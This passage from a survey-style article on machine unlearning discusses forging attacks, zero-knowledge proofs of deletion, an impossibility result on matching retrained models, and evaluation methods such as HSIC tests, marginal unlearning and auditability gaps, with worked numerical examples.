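At the start of training on CIFAR-10, $\bar p_{\text{auto}}$ is about 0.1. A typical batch contains 10% cars and leaves the bias almost unchanged, while a batch without cars lowers it by about 0.001 at a learning rate of 0.01. That difference is about a thousand times the largest rounding error Suliman and colleagues found at 32-bit precision. Forging may therefore be a realistic threat when a company has to delete a few images, but it is much less realistic when the company has to delete a whole class.

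### Proof to an outsider and an honest benchmark

Forging requires a dishonest model owner. A researcher who trains ten networks without images of cars knows which images went into them, and rewriting a log can't change how those networks classify cars. Comparing an unlearned model with these networks therefore remains valid.

Thudi and colleagues show that a single model's closeness to some retrained model doesn't prove that its owner deleted anything. But the definition of exact unlearning compares the whole distribution of models that two procedures produce. Thudi and colleagues answer that a company could choose its batches so that even these distributions match. The company would then be picking retained images to imitate the deleted ones, which is a different training procedure from ordinary retraining with random batches. The definition still works if it specifies the training procedure,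 including how batches are drawn, and this fits their own conclusion that unlearning is a property of algorithms. Specifying the procedure also means that "plausible deniability" has to require more than the possibility of reaching the same model without the data.

An outsider still needs evidence that the company ran the right procedure. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops a version based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it performed a computation without revealing the data. Such a proof isn't enough by itself because, as Thudi and colleagues warn, a company could first search for forged batches and then truthfully prove that it computed with them. *zkUnlearner* therefore treats resistance to forging as a separate requirement, and its definition also covers replacement batches of a different size.

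Even a model retrained without a person's data can carry a trace of that person. *Forget Unlearning*, a 2023 conference paper, considers people who decide whether to delete their data after seeing the published model. Suppose a face classifier keeps confusing several people with Anna, and they all ask the company to remove their photographs. Anna later does the same. The data left for retraining contains no one who looks like Anna, and that gap exists only because she was once in the data. Retraining removes what the model learned from her photographs, but it can't undo her effect on which other photographs remain. The experiments on class unlearning avoid this problem because the researchers choose the forget class in advance.

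### Training order and the impossibility result

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) questions whether a practical method can match a retrained model. It studies models trained in several stages, each on different data, and "local" unlearning methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. The order of the stages affects the trained model, but a local method has no information about that order.

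An example with one parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0, shows the difficulty. Stage A pulls $\theta$ toward 1 and stage B pulls it toward 0, but a penalty for moving away from the previous value means each stage moves $\theta$ only halfway to its target. If A comes first, $\theta$ goes to 0.5 and then B brings it to 0.25. If B comes first, $\theta$ stays at 0 and then A brings it to 0.5. A model retrained without A ends at 0.

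Suppose we now unlearn A by gradient ascent, with a step size that increases each model's distance from 1 by 10% at each step. The first model reaches 0 after about three steps and the second after about seven, so no fixed number of steps is right for both. After ten steps, the gap between them has grown from 0.25 to about 0.65.

The theorem extends this to linear regression with more parameters than examples. Let $\Delta_0$ be the difference between the parameters of two models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. Gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ on $k$ forgotten examples, whose inputs form the rows of $X_U$, turns it after $t$ steps into

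$$\Delta_t = \Big(I + \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top X_U\Big)^t \Delta_0.$$

The targets of the forgotten examples cancel when we subtract one model from the other. Differences in directions spanned by the forgotten inputs grow exponentially, while those in all other directions stay the same. From some step onward, the average squared difference $d_t$ between the two models' predictions on $m$ test inputs satisfies

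$$d_t \ge \frac{\sigma_U^2\,\|P_U\Delta_0\|^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho)^{2t}.$$

Here $P_U$ projects onto the span of the forgotten inputs, $\sigma_U > 0$ measures how strongly the test inputs respond to those directions, and $\rho > 0$ is a growth rate. If both models were within an average squared distance $\epsilon$ of the same retrained model, they would be within $4\epsilon$ of each other. So once the right-hand side exceeds $4\epsilon$, at least one of them must be farther than $\epsilon$ from that retrained model.

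Giving each training order its own retrained reference would not solve the problem for gradient ascent, because the distance between two fixed references stays constant while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing. The theorem still calls for caution, because it concerns long runs, and gradient ascent eventually damages any model, whatever its training history. The theorem could therefore be describing a familiar failure.

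Yu and colleagues therefore also tested short runs on language models. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the first three in a fixed order and placed the refusals first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent or one of two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO. Without the refusals, all four training sequences are identical, so a single retrained reference is appropriate here.

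The table shows how far the average log-probability of refusals fell after one epoch of gradient ascent. Higher numbers mean more forgetting.

| Position of the refusals | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

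Models that had just learned the refusals forgot them most slowly in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, although Yu and colleagues count only one exception. In the largest Qwen model, refusals even became more likely. The change in mathematics accuracy after unlearning also differed between orderings by more than 20%. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama, the published changes after gradient ascent range from 0.12 to 0.36, which appear to be gains, although Yu and colleagues call them degradation.

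Training order also affected how unlearning changed the likelihood of different responses. In a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, each of 40 unsafe prompts had two compliant answers with different wording and one refusal. The model learned the three responses in one of six orders, and gradient ascent then unlearned one of the compliant answers. In four orders, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, both compliant answers became less likely than the refusal. A test of the unlearned wording alone would miss this difference, which is similar to whether an image classifier that has forgotten cars labels them as trucks or frogs.

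These experiments did not include a retrained reference. The differences among the four models show that they can't all closely match a retrained model, but not which comes closest or how far away the others are.

The result also has limited relevance to image classifiers, most of which train in a single stage on shuffled data. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use retained data, such as fine-tuning, SCRUB and TREW. Gradient ascent and DELETE are closer to their setting because these methods train only on forgotten images. The formula for $\Delta_t$ holds whatever caused the initial difference, so gradient ascent could also amplify differences between original models trained with different seeds. This might partly explain why Lanyon and colleagues found that the original training seed can matter so much.

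Yu and colleagues conclude that a method can't be local, ignore the training history and guarantee retrain equivalence all at once, and they suggest that the field may have to give up retrain equivalence. It could instead give up locality, since a method that trains on some retained data may have a better chance of achieving retrain equivalence, though they warn that the amount of data needed can become large. Their theorem limits what certain methods can achieve, but researchers can still use a retrained model to measure how far those methods fall short.

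### Evaluation without a retrained model

Cost is a more practical objection, and two groups propose tests that avoid retraining. Zhang and colleagues split a set of forgotten images into two random halves and compute the network's representations of both. They then measure the dependence between the halves with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion,

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{Tr}(KHLH),$$

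where $K$ and $L$ are tables of similarities within each half, $n$ is the number of images in each, and $H$ subtracts averages. Shuffling one half 200 times gives a distribution of values. The forgotten set passes if its distribution is closer to that of images the model never saw than to that of images it trained on.

Zhang and colleagues checked the test on retrained models, where they knew the right answer. With a random 10% of CIFAR-10 removed, the test classified sets of 1,000 images with an F1 score (1 is perfect) of 0.95 for ResNet-18 but only 0.66 for All-CNN. On unlearned ResNet-18 models, it classified 83% of the forgotten sets as unseen after random labelling, 52% after SalUn and 4% after a method called Unroll, compared with 94% for retrained models. An ordinary membership attack gave nearly the same result, about 0.3, for the retrained models and all three unlearning methods.

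Passing this test is a weaker requirement than matching a retrained model. The model with random labels passed most of the time, yet it classified 98.6% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 93.3% for the retrained one. The test also needs hundreds of forgotten images and two reference sets, one the model trained on and one it didn't.

The statistic would also be harder to use when a whole class is removed. Because the images are paired at random, it probably reflects how the representations are spread out rather than real links between pairs. The representations of a thousand cars are spread differently from those of a thousand mixed images, whether or not the network trained on them. The reference sets would therefore have to contain cars too, but after class removal the training data has no cars left for the trained-on set.

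Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, replace the retrained reference. They object that the retrained model is unknown and depends on chance, so nobody can audit a comparison with it. In their alternative, marginal unlearning, a fair coin decides whether an image comes from the retained data or from a mixture of retained and forgotten data. An observer who sees only the model's output guesses which source the image came from. The model satisfies $\varepsilon$-marginal unlearning if no output shifts the odds between the two sources by more than a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. Checking this requires the original data and the released model, but no retraining.

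For class unlearning, this criterion rewards the wrong behaviour. Take the retrained model from the earlier worked example, which labels cars as trucks with a probability of 0.80, and suppose the observer sees only labels. One ninth of the retained images are trucks. If cars make up 10% of the mixture, its share of "truck" labels is

$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{9} + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.18,$$

which is 1.62 times the share in the retained data. The retrained model therefore has an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.48, while a model that spreads cars evenly over the nine retained labels has an $\varepsilon$ of zero. The test would prefer the evenly spread model, although its behaviour on cars is nothing like a retrained model's.

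Xu and Strohmer do prove a link to retraining. The total variation distance between the overall outputs of the unlearned and retrained models on the mixture is at most the sum of three terms. The first depends on how well each model performs on the retained data, and the second on how much the unlearned model's outputs reveal about the source. The third is the distance between the retrained model's outputs on the retained data and on the mixture. In the car example, the third term is $0.1 \times 0.69$, or about 0.07, which equals the distance between the evenly spread model and the retrained one. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out any of this mismatch, and computing the third term would require the retrained model.

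The image experiment removes 99.5% of the training images of the digit 3 from MNIST. Part of its training loss is a simplified version of the criterion that compares average class probabilities. The network can minimise that part by spreading its predictions for the forgotten 3s over the digits in the same proportions as the retained images. The criterion is better suited to removing random examples, which come from the same mixture of classes as the retained images.

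### Evidence for the person who asked

Someone who requests deletion may want proof more than a precise match with a retrained model. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose auditability as a fourth requirement for language models, alongside forgetting, retained performance and resistance to membership attacks. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the provider computes

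$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\log p_{\text{orig}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{unl}}(y_t)\big],$$

where each probability takes the question and the earlier tokens into account. $G$ is large when the unlearned model finds the answer much less likely than the original did. Auditability is high if $G$ separates the deleted data from the retained data.

None of the eleven unlearning methods they tested met all four requirements. NPO and two others failed only on retained performance, while gradient ascent was not auditable. Their remedy combines GapWiden and GapVeil. GapWiden trains the model further until $G$ reaches at least 6 on the deleted data, which makes each token about 400 times less likely on average. GapVeil then lets the original model draft an answer, rejects the draft if its $G$ is too high, and tries again with the rejected words blocked. With both, all eleven methods reached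 a retrained model's level of auditability and resistance to attacks. Retained performance improved for nine but remained lower than after retraining.

This is evidence that something changed on the deleted data, but it is not evidence of deletion. If we applied $G$ to the true label in an image classifier, deleting the automobile output would give a perfect audit result, however the model then classified cars. The provider also computes $G$ itself, so the user has to trust the party being audited. GapVeil keeps the original model in use, and its weights still contain everything it learned from the deleted data. Tiwary and colleagues still use a retrained model as the standard for their scores.

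### What the deletion is for

Suppose the owner of a mushroom app has to delete all photographs of death caps after a copyright claim. A model retrained without them may label a death cap as a similar-looking edible species. Retraining would satisfy the copyright claim, but a user who trusted the label could eat the mushroom and die.

The retrained model shows what the app would do without those photographs, which is not guaranteed to be safe. The owner can add a rule that makes the app reply "unknown" to unfamiliar mushrooms. If the rule is derived only from the remaining photographs, it can also be part of the retrained model's training procedure, so the comparison stays valid. If the rule is meant to recognise death caps specifically, the owner needs photographs of them from another source.

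In a 2026 position paper on language models, Yoon and colleagues reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, with retraining as the baseline. They treat teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, blocking a topic or replacing a fact as different tasks, because somebody has to decide what the model should do. For example, a request to forget how to make bombs doesn't specify whether the model may still explain general chemistry.

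Their survey of benchmarks shows that the goals are easily confused. TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, compares unlearned models with a retrained one, but several later studies skip that comparison and count any failure to reproduce an answer as forgetting. A model that refuses every question would do well on such a test, although a retrained model might still give a partly correct answer. WMDP measures whether a model does worse on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. It doesn't define a set of training data to delete, so it has no retrained model to compare with.

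The position paper defines what "unlearning" should mean, and class unlearning fits that definition easily because the forget set is every training image with a given label. Whether a particular user needs a retrained model is a separate question. A company that only wants its product to stop outputting the label "automobile" doesn't need one unless it also claims to have removed the influence of the car images.

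That stronger claim covers more than the answers about cars. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on mathematical solutions its developer had no right to use. Even if the model can no longer reproduce those solutions, it may have become better at mathematics in general. It should keep that ability only if a retrained model would have it too. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers with their bird test.
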